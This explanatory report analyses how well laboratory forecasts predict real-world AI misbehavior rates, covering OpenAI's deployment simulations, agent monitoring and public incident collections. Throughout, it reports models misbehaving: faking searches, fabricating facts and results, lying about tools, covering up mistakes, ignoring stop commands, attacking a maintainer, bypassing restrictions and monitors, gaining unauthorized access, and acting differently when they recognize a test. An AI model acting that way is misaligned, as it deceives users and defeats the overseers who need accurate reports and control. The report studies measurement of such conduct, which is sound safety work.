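Across the 11 content categories, the median error fell from about 1.9-fold to about 1.55-fold (own calculation). A better simulation may not explain all of this improvement. OpenAI's measured rate of sexual content for the older GPT-5.2 rose from 59.5 in the system card to 88.7 in the paper, so the measurement or the sample must also have changed.

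OpenAI expected real rates to be lower than the card's forecasts, but the realized rate was higher in 10 of the 11 categories.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all the models, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. When the field rate in a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for adversarial scores.

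Forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 60 combinations of model and category. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, so a method that ranks common and rare misbehaviors correctly will have a high correlation. Even forecasts that were all exactly ten times too low would have a correlation of 1.

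The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 322.3. Nine of the 20 forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low (own calculation), which is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

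### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues first predicted that the simulation would beat a very simple forecast, that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. They scored each forecast p against the observed share θ using the negative log-likelihood per reply:

−[θ × ln p + (1 − θ) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. The test statistic is the simulation's score minus the simple forecast's, averaged across categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The p-value is the share of all possible sign patterns that give an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed one.

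The same test, applied to the second hypothesis, compared the simulation with forecasts from adversarial scores. Only nine categories had adversarial scores, so there were 2⁹, or 512, possible sign patterns.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rate | p-value against adversarial scores |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, still blind to the outcome | 0.20 | 0.006 |
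| Corrected after seeing the outcome | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed a coding error that had made the adversarial forecasts too weak. They also fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made the simple forecast look worse than it was. With both corrections, the data do not support the first hypothesis. Williams and colleagues say the final result for the second hypothesis should not count as confirmatory, despite a p-value below 0.05.

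However, p = 0.66 does not show that the simulation is no better than assuming no change. The test has little power because the score gives most weight to common misbehaviors, which makes the result depend on a few categories. The 20 differences add up to 0.00065 in favor of the no-change forecast. Fabricated facts contributed 0.00100 and calculator hacking 0.00057 in that direction, while lying about tools contributed 0.00097 in favor of the simulation. The simulation was also closer on extremism, but that contributed only 0.00001.

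GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in eight of the 11 where it changed by more.

### The smallest difference the samples could detect

The next table gives the study's minimum detectable ratio for one category, calculated for this report assuming 200,000 simulated replies, 700,000 real ones, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The exact figures use the conditional test.

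| Laboratory rate per 100,000 | Expected simulated events | Planning formula | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.95 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

The samples were large enough to detect a 25% increase in the most common content violations, but they could easily miss a fourfold increase in the rarest ones.

The real sample sizes may differ from these assumptions. Williams and colleagues report searching 700,000 conversations for new misbehavior, but they do not state the size of the validation sample they used to check the forecasts. They also measure sample sizes in conversations but calculate rates per reply. GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 would require at least 670,000 graded replies even if only one broke the policy, so some conversations probably supplied several replies.

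The size of the field sample matters little here. At a laboratory rate of 1 per 100,000, the exact minimum detectable ratio would be 5.7 with 350,000 real replies and 4.4 with an unlimited number (own calculation). The limit comes from the size of the simulated sample, which OpenAI could increase by replaying more conversations.

### Testing individual categories

The same assumptions allow a test of each GPT-5.4 forecast. Multiplying the published rates by the sample sizes gives approximate counts. The forecasts include the half event that Williams and colleagues add to each count, so the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two simulated events. The p-values and exact intervals below are this report's own calculations, using the conditional test.

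| Category | Forecast and realized rate | Simulated and real events | Realized rate divided by forecast | p-value | 90% interval for R | Equivalent at M = 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 and 110.2 | 184 and 771 | 1.20 | 0.029 | 1.04 to 1.38 | Yes |
| Violence | 11.5 and 13.7 | 23 and 96 | 1.19 | 0.52 | 0.80 to 1.82 | No |
| Extremism | 1.3 and 4.6 | 2 and 32 | 3.5 | 0.022 | 1.4 to 27 | No |
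| Self-harm | 5.5 and 3.7 | 11 and 26 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 to 1.33 | No |
| Harassment | 36.5 and 63.4 | 73 and 444 | 1.74 | Below 0.0001 | 1.41 to 2.16 | No |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 and 35.2 | 3 and 246 | 21 | Below 0.0001 | 9 to 87 | No |

A 1.2-fold gap for sexual content and a 3.5-fold gap for extremism have almost the same p-value, because there were 955 events for sexual content and only 34 for extremism. Ranking the categories by p-value would treat the two gaps as equally important. The intervals are more informative because they show that the field rate of sexual content was at most about 1.4 times the forecast, while the rate of extremism could have been more than 20 times its forecast.

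For sexual content, the simulated and production rates differ significantly but are also equivalent within a factor of 1.5. The simulation was slightly wrong, but a developer who accepts that margin could still rely on it. For violence, the gap was the same size but there were only about an eighth as many events, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

Some of these results are fragile. If three simulated replies had broken the extremism policy instead of two, the p-value would have been 0.064. If related replies doubled the variance of the counts, the p-value for sexual content would rise to about 0.12.

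Nine of the 20 categories differ significantly at the 5% level. Six of these are still clearly significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the hate category is borderline. Five categories are equivalent at M = 1.5, including two that also differ significantly. The remaining eight show neither a difference nor equivalence, even though the study is unusually large (own calculations).

### Gaps larger than the usual forecast error

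A significant gap may still be normal for this method. If half of all forecasts are wrong by a factor of less than 1.5, and the errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale, their standard deviation is

t = ln 1.5 / 0.674 ≈ 0.60

where 0.674 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in size half the time. Treating t as variation between deployments gives a threshold for an unusual gap. An observed gap stands out at the 5% level if it exceeds e^(1.96 × 0.60), or about 3.2-fold. By the e^(2.80t) formula, the true gap must be about 5.4-fold for an 80% chance of standing out (own calculations).

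By this standard, the gap for sexual content is unremarkable. Only the gaps for extremism and calculator hacking exceed 3.2-fold. Correcting for the 20 categories raises the threshold to about sixfold, and only the gap for calculator hacking exceeds that.

This calculation is rough. The median error includes sampling error, so it overstates t slightly. The normal distribution probably causes a larger error in the other direction, because it makes a 21-fold miss almost impossible. Calculating t from all 20 GPT-5.4 errors gives 0.87 and raises the 80% threshold to about 11-fold. Leaving out calculator hacking lowers the threshold to about five-fold (own calculations). Forecasts for more models would give a better estimate of how often such large errors occur.

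### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different messages, or because the simulation does not fully reproduce the real environment. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Writing r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, the full error is a product of two ratios:

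r(real) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(real) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the prefixes are the same. The second measures the effect of changing the prefixes. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users. They have since fixed that difference. Even if the environment were perfect and the largest error were about 2.5-fold, normally distributed errors in 20 categories would have t ≈ 0.43. A gap would still have to be about 3.4-fold to have an 80% chance of being flagged as unusual (own calculation).

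Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. This variation was larger than the change from one model to the next in the median category, but smaller in the quarter of categories with the most variation. Some of it may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, because these are more like what the next model will receive than conversations from a few months earlier.

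A sample of 700,000 conversations gives a precise estimate of the rate for two weeks of March 2026, but the rate in May could fall outside the confidence interval.

### A threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.00286% or more. This threshold follows from four steps:

1. Assume that the search always finds a new behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample.
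2. Allow for up to ten new behaviors. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, each may have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.
3. Find the expected count λ at which a Poisson count is below ten with that probability. The condition is Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k! = 0.005, summed over k = 0 to 9, and its solution is λ ≈ 20.
4. Divide by the sample size: 20 / 700,000 = 0.0000286, or about one reply in 35,000.

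The search found no new behavior, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for a sample of this size. The threshold of 2.86 is almost seven times as high because it allows for the search missing behaviors with only a few examples. If the search needed 20 examples instead of ten, the threshold would be about 4.8 (own calculation).

Little evidence supports the assumption in step 1. The only new misalignment Williams and colleagues know of in these deployments is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. They found in retrospect that their search would have detected it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and a subtler behavior might go unnoticed even with many examples. A behavior just below the threshold would still occur about 286 times in ten million replies.

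### Recognizing a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will misbehave less often in the laboratory than in the field, even if the prompts are realistic. Williams and colleagues measured in three ways how often GPT-5.2 could recognize a test or reasoned about one. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test. One monitor checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and another looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone oversees or scores the model.

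| Source | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The simulation is far closer to real use than any of the traditional tests. The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

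With 224,000 to 300,000 conversations in each sample, even small differences between the simulation and real use are statistically significant. The ratio between the two rates is 1.05 for conversations judged to be tests, a difference too small to matter. The ratio is about 2.6 for mentions of an alignment evaluation (90% interval 1.7 to 3.9), so those rates do not pass an equivalence test even at M = 2 (own calculations).

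If GPT-5.2 never misbehaved in conversations that the separate copy judged to be tests, and misbehaved equally often in all others, R would change by less than 1%. The change is this small because the shares judged to be tests were similar, at 5.12% and 5.38%. In the tests for scheming, if the model never misbehaved when it mentioned an evaluation, the field rate would be about 1.4 times the laboratory rate (own calculations). The effect could be larger if the model sometimes recognized a test without saying so.

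Many of the traditional tests were also small. Several scheming tests had about 300 runs and no mentions of an evaluation. The 95% upper bound on the rate of mentions in such a test is 1%, more than 50 times the rate in real conversations (own calculation).

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

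The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a category, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. For misaligned behaviors, the average error was 2.5-fold when the grader could see that reasoning and 3.1-fold when it could not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

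Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report higher averages for misaligned behaviors, 3.6-fold with the reasoning and 4.0-fold without it. They explain that some of their figures differ from the paper's because they analyzed more models. The paper's averages cover GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and theirs add GPT-5 and the older o3.

WildChat was least accurate for six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Its errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short leave few chances for the failures that occur in long tasks.

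Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This implies t ≈ 1.2, so a true gap would have to be about 30-fold to have an 80% chance of being distinguishable from the usual forecast error (own calculation). An auditor could use WildChat to identify common misbehaviors, but could rarely use it to show that a developer's published rate was several times too low.

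### Simulating coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their behavior depends on files, tools and network services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a separate model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% before the imitating model had these aids.

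When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, its simulated misalignment rates were similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". This doesn't tell us how large a difference could have gone undetected with these samples. A simulated session can also look realistic without containing the rare tool failure that would have led the model to misbehave.

### Use for later models

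OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. To check the simulation itself, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the rates with the real ones. The median error was 1.2-fold. OpenAI describes the larger errors in rare categories as mostly consistent with noise, based on this band:

|log₂ R| ≤ 1.645 / (ln 2 × √k_eff), where 1/k_eff = 1/x_L + 1/x_F

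Here x_L and x_F are the simulated and real counts. This is a difference test at the 10% level. A gap falls outside the band if it exceeds 1.18-fold with k_eff = 100, or 3.2-fold with k_eff = 2 (own calculation). A rare category inside the band could therefore still have a large error.

OpenAI also compared simulations of the two models using Fisher's exact test at the 10% level. It found a 40% increase in sexual content and a roughly 40% decrease in harmful mental health responses. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories.

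OpenAI writes that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much since it made them. Its harassment forecast was about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that drop probably comes from changes in the measurement, since the direct comparison found no significant change in harassment between the two models.

### Traffic the study left out

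The main study covers ChatGPT conversations with "Thinking" models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employee use, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software. Each simulation covers only one reply, so it cannot show how a user and a model would influence each other over a longer exchange. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

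If the excluded uses make up a share w of all traffic and have a misbehavior rate g times that of the included uses, the overall rate is

(1 − w) + w × g

times the measured one. If half of all use were outside the study and had five times the misbehavior rate, the overall rate would be three times the measured one (own calculation). A perfect match between the simulation and the included conversations would not reveal this. The values of w and g are unknown, and the excluded API and coding traffic includes much of the agentic work for which public conversations gave the worst forecasts.

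## Monitoring alerts and public incident reports

In OpenAI's deployment simulation study, researchers graded samples of real replies. Most other field counts lack a reliable count of the interactions they cover, or miss an unknown share of the events. A developer can therefore have thousands of alerts or incident reports and still be unable to tell whether the field rate matches the laboratory rate.

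### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to the trade site IT Brief UK, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer or user does not share.

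If a monitor raises no alerts in n runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of severe cases, assuming the monitor catches all of them. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(s × n).

"Tens of millions" could mean anything from 20 to 90 million. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound for both ends of that range (own calculation, assuming independent runs).

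| Share of severe cases detected | Severe cases per million runs, 20 million runs | Same, 90 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 15 | 3.3 |

Even if the monitor detects only 1% of cases, the bound is far lower than any laboratory test of agents could give. However, a model that schemes coherently might also hide its scheming from the monitor, so the detection probability s is hardest to estimate for these cases. If the monitor could not detect them at all, zero alerts would put no bound on their rate.

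Monitoring data could show that a laboratory test overstates the field rate even if there were no alerts. Suppose a representative test of 10,000 runs produced one severe case, and 20 million field runs produced no alerts. The conditional test would show a significantly lower field rate if the monitor detected at least 1% of severe cases (own calculation, one-sided 5% test).

There are many more moderate alerts, but they are harder to interpret, partly because many came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. If tests caused between 20% and 80% of the 1,000 alerts, the rate of alerts in ordinary use was between 0.2 and 4 per 100,000 runs. That is an 18-fold range, whereas the random error in a count of 1,000 is only about 3% (own calculations). An alert only prompts someone to review a conversation, so the rate of confirmed misbehavior could be lower. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty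 by publishing the exact number of runs and the number of confirmed cases outside the tests.

### Scheming reports on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research institute, produced the most carefully documented count from outside the companies. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word linked to scheming or to a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9.

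| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The count covers "scheming-related" behavior, which includes open disobedience as well as deception. In one case, an agent bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite several commands to stop.

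Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this is not a field rate. The denominator counts posts that a model, told to include doubtful cases, had already picked out as possible evidence of misbehavior. If the screening had let through twice as many irrelevant posts, the ratio would have halved without any AI system behaving differently. A field rate would require the number of times people used AI systems in ways that could have produced such an incident, and most of those uses are never mentioned on X.

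The total also depends heavily on the minimum score required. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared Opus 4.6 with two human reviewers on 52 posts, and the model agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure a small false-positive rate. If Opus 4.6 had wrongly accepted 0.1% of the screened posts, about 180 of the 895 accepted posts would be false positives (own calculation).

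### The rise in reports

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the screening increased by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3.

Chance cannot explain this rise. The 95% interval for the ratio is 3.8 to 6.4 if incidents are independent. The published test statistics imply that the variance of the daily counts was about 1.6 times what a Poisson distribution predicts, which widens the interval to 3.5 to 6.9 (own calculations). False positives are also an unlikely explanation. At a constant error rate, they would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts screened, which would have made the rise look smaller.

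The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI systems and how often they post what goes wrong:

growth in incidents = growth in use × growth in the misbehavior rate × growth in the share of incidents reported

If the use of AI agents doubled and the share of incidents that users posted rose by a factor of 2.45, those two changes would explain the whole rise in reported incidents without any change in the misbehavior rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise may come from a greater tendency to misbehave, more use of agents, or more attention to good evidence. Reported incidents grew almost three times as fast as general discussion of scheming, so a simple rise in interest is a less likely explanation. But this comparison can't rule out that users became better at recognizing incidents and documenting them with screenshots.

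The institute now keeps a running count of incidents, the Loss of Control Observatory. The Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026) gives its latest figures, dated August 28, as 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026. The daily rate was 1.9 times as high in July as in June, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.3 (own calculation).

The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry on these figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But July does not look like a record, because it had 9.9 incidents a day and the last 32 days of the earlier paper's data had 10.0. If the method stayed the same, the count fell by almost half between early March and June and then returned to its earlier level. Such swings may be due to changes in reporting as well as in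 the models. Publicity is one possible cause, because news of OpenAI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face came out in July.

### Other public collections

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* listed 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents in July 2026. Its collectors search GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and a language model labels each report. The published figure excludes posts from X and reports that the model labeled with a confidence below 0.9. The collectors describe the entries as "reports, not verified events".

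The number of reward hacking reports depends heavily on the definition. The site labels 217 of the reports, or 6.0%, as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness, meaning that an agent did more than the user wanted. The collectors' write-up, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the whole collection of 3,607 reports as reward hacking. The two counts differ 17-fold because of the definition, not sampling.

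The shares within such a collection can be misleading too. The site rates 121 of the 3,607 reports, or 3.4%, as severe. Users are probably more likely to report a deleted database than a small annoyance. If they were ten times as likely to report a severe incident as a less severe one, about 0.35% of all incidents, reported or not, would be severe (own calculation).

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller and more selective catalogue. METR is a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models. By June 2026 it had listed 44 incidents in which an agent clearly and knowingly acted against its user's intention:

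- 18 came from its own capability tests. These were the most interesting examples from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
- 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7 and 1 for Opus 4.6.
- 3 came from an OpenAI blog post.
- 2 came from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

The counts of 13 incidents for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6 depend partly on how many runs Anthropic reviewed and how many cases it chose to describe, so they do not show that Mythos Preview misbehaved 13 times as often. At least 18 of the 44 incidents happened in tests, so the total is not a count of field incidents. METR also warns that companies may have missed much more severe cases or kept them private.

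General databases cover a wider range of events. In September 2026, the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database was 1,697, and the OECD monitor listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards. In incident 1,697, a police officer used a license-plate reader to track a woman, which is misuse by a person rather than misbehavior by a model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news stories favor dramatic cases and tend to miss technical ones. The OECD also notes that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a falling share of all AI news, so the apparent trend in incidents depends on which measure is used.

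### The reporting-fraction limit

The reporting fraction, a, is the share of real field events that end up in the count. An incident reaches the observatory only if someone notices it, recognizes that it matters and posts it on X, as Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* explains. The search and the grader must then pick it up. If users noticed half of all incidents, recognized half of those and posted one in 50 of the ones they recognized, and the search found half of the posts, then

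a = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25%

These shares are invented, and nobody has measured them. If each could be wrong by a factor of 1.8, their product could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

Uncertainty in a sets a limit on the comparison with the laboratory, which follows in four steps:

1. With a field exposure of n_F, the expected number of reports is a × n_F × p_F, where p_F is the true field rate.
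2. Dividing by n_F and then by the laboratory rate gives an observed ratio of aR instead of R.
3. The analyst corrects this by dividing by a best guess, a_0. The corrected ratio is R × (a / a_0).
4. If a could be anywhere from a_0 / k to k × a_0, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from R / k to k × R.

A true ratio of k can therefore look like exact agreement. More reports reduce the random error in the observed ratio but do not change k.

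The risk of missing a difference is even larger than this suggests. A careful analyst would report a difference only if the corrected ratio were above k, because an error in a_0 could explain a smaller one. If a is at the bottom of its range, the true ratio must then exceed k² before the analyst reports a difference. The next table also gives the true ratio that has an 80% chance of detection, assuming an unlimited number of reports and treating the range for a as a 95% interval on a log scale (own calculation).

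| k | True R that can look like 1 | True R detected with 80% power | True R detected wherever a lies in its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 27 | 100 |

Suppose one million people each start 100 coding-agent runs a month, for a total of 100 million runs. The laboratory rate is 10 incidents per 100,000 runs, and a public collection receives 300 reports a month, about as many as the observatory counted in July. The table shows what those reports would imply about the field rate if different fractions of incidents were reported (invented case, own calculation).

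| Reporting fraction | Real misbehaviors a month | Field rate per 100,000 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3% | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.3% | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |

The random error in a count of 300 is about ±11% at the 95% level, which is negligible compared with the hundredfold range in the last column. An analyst who guessed a reporting fraction of 3% would find perfect agreement with the laboratory test, even if the true fraction were 0.3% and the model misbehaved ten times as often in the field as in the laboratory. Outsiders usually don't know the number of runs either. An error in that number has the same effect as an error in the reporting fraction, and the two errors can multiply.

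### How incomplete drug safety reports are

For a sense of scale from medicine, the US reporting system had received 11 reports of intussusception within a week of a dose after about 1.5 million doses of the RotaShield vaccine.

The number of vaccinated infants must have been between about 500,000, if each received all three doses, and 1.5 million, if each received one. At the excess risk that later studies found, the vaccine would have caused 45 to 300 extra cases. With the 15 or so cases that the CDC expected by chance, the total is 60 to 315, so the 11 reports represent roughly 3% to 18% of the total (own calculation, assuming that all the extra cases occurred within a week of a dose).

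Even in hindsight, the reporting fraction for a serious bowel obstruction is uncertain by a factor of about five from the bottom of the range to the top, or 2.3 either side of the middle, even though doctors treated these infants and had an official system for reporting such cases. A programmer who catches an agent in a lie has less reason to tell anyone, and many people who receive a false answer never find out.

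### What incident counts can show

A single well-documented case proves that a behavior happens outside the laboratory and is not purely a product of artificial tests, but it does not show how often the behavior occurs. In the highest-scoring incident in *Scheming in the wild*, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found agents that bypassed restrictions on deleting files and agents that invented results, behaviors that researchers had previously documented mainly in experiments.

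If every reported incident is genuine and appears only once, there can't be more reports than incidents, so reports also give a lower bound on the field rate. In the invented case above, 300 reports from 100 million runs would mean a rate of at least 0.3 per 100,000. This bound is usually too low to contradict a laboratory test. A test that finds no misbehavior in 10,000 trials is still compatible with rates of up to 30 per 100,000, and the collection would need more than 30,000 reports a month to show a higher field rate (own calculation).

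Trends are informative if the reporting fraction stays stable and the analyst can measure growth in use. With June's count of 158 as a baseline, the observatory could detect a month-to-month rise of about 35% with 80% power, or about 45% if daily counts vary as much as in the earlier data (own calculation). But a single widely read news story could easily change the number of reports by that much.

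Negative controls, like those in the flu vaccine study, can help separate the effect of publicity from a change in the models' behavior. The control here would be a type of post that responds to publicity but not to the models' behavior. *Scheming in the wild* used posts about scheming in general, which are an imperfect control because more real incidents also lead to more discussion. A sudden jump in the count is still a reason to investigate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their count with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report reactions to medicines and is useful even though regulators cannot verify every report.

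### Estimating completeness from overlapping sources

If two sources record the same kind of event independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many events both missed. This is the capture–recapture method, which biologists developed to count animals. Suppose that one source finds M events, another finds C, and m of these are the same events. If the sources are independent, the share of the second source's events that the first one also found, m/C, estimates the first source's completeness. The estimated total is

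N̂ = M × C / m

For example, if two collections contained 700 and 400 incidents and ten appeared in both, the estimated total number of incidents would be 28,000. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 15,000 to 58,000, mostly because there are only ten matches (own calculation). Missed matches inflate the estimate. If the analyst recognized only five of the ten, it would double.

OpenAI's monitoring provides limited evidence of this kind. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others too. The formula would then give a completeness of 100%, but the certainty of that estimate depends on the number of employee reports. If there were C reports and all were flagged, the one-sided 95% lower bound on completeness is 0.05^(1/C), which is 55% for 5 reports, 86% for 20 and 97% for 100 (own calculation).

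These bounds hold only if the cases that employees report are typical. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, obviously in 200 cases and subtly in 800. The monitor flags all the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones, or 280 in total. Employees report 40 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. Because the monitor also flagged all 40, the formula gives a total of 280 cases and a completeness of 100%, although the true completeness is 28%. When two sources tend to find the same easy cases, the count will almost always look more complete than it is.

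Public collections have the opposite problem, because they cover different populations. The observatory searches only X, the published part of Reward Hacking in the Wild excludes X, and METR relies mainly on its own tests and company documents. They will share few incidents whatever the true total, so the formula could give a very large estimate that means little. A better estimate would need two searches for the same behavior over the same period, with enough detail to match individual incidents. With a third source, the analyst could also check whether some pairs of sources overlap more than they would if they were independent.

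A developer, unlike outsiders, can also plant known misbehaviors and count how many the monitor finds. OpenAI's deliberate tests already produced many of its alerts. If OpenAI published how many cases its staff planted and how many of those the monitor flagged, readers could estimate s directly, although planted cases may be easier to detect than real ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

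Both companies disclosed more individual incidents during 2026. On September 16, OpenAI described six cases of unexpected or concerning behavior and said it would now investigate and report misalignment, according to the magazine Mother Jones. In those cases, its models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, noted in its review of July that Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

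The public cases are a small selection. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that the two companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, and that most of the results are not public. Many of these incidents apparently come from internal safety tests that encourage this behavior. A total that combined them with incidents from ordinary use would give neither a laboratory rate nor a field rate.

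Neither account gives the number of runs behind the disclosed cases, although OpenAI's March figures include a rough exposure and its deployment simulation study gives rates for named categories. For individual incidents, not knowing the number of runs adds more uncertainty than the small count does. Anthropic's three incidents would imply an observed rate of 30 per 100,000 if they came from 10,000 comparable runs, but 0.3 per 100,000 if they came from a million. These rates differ by a factor of 100, while the 95% confidence interval for a count of three spans about a 14-fold range (own calculations).
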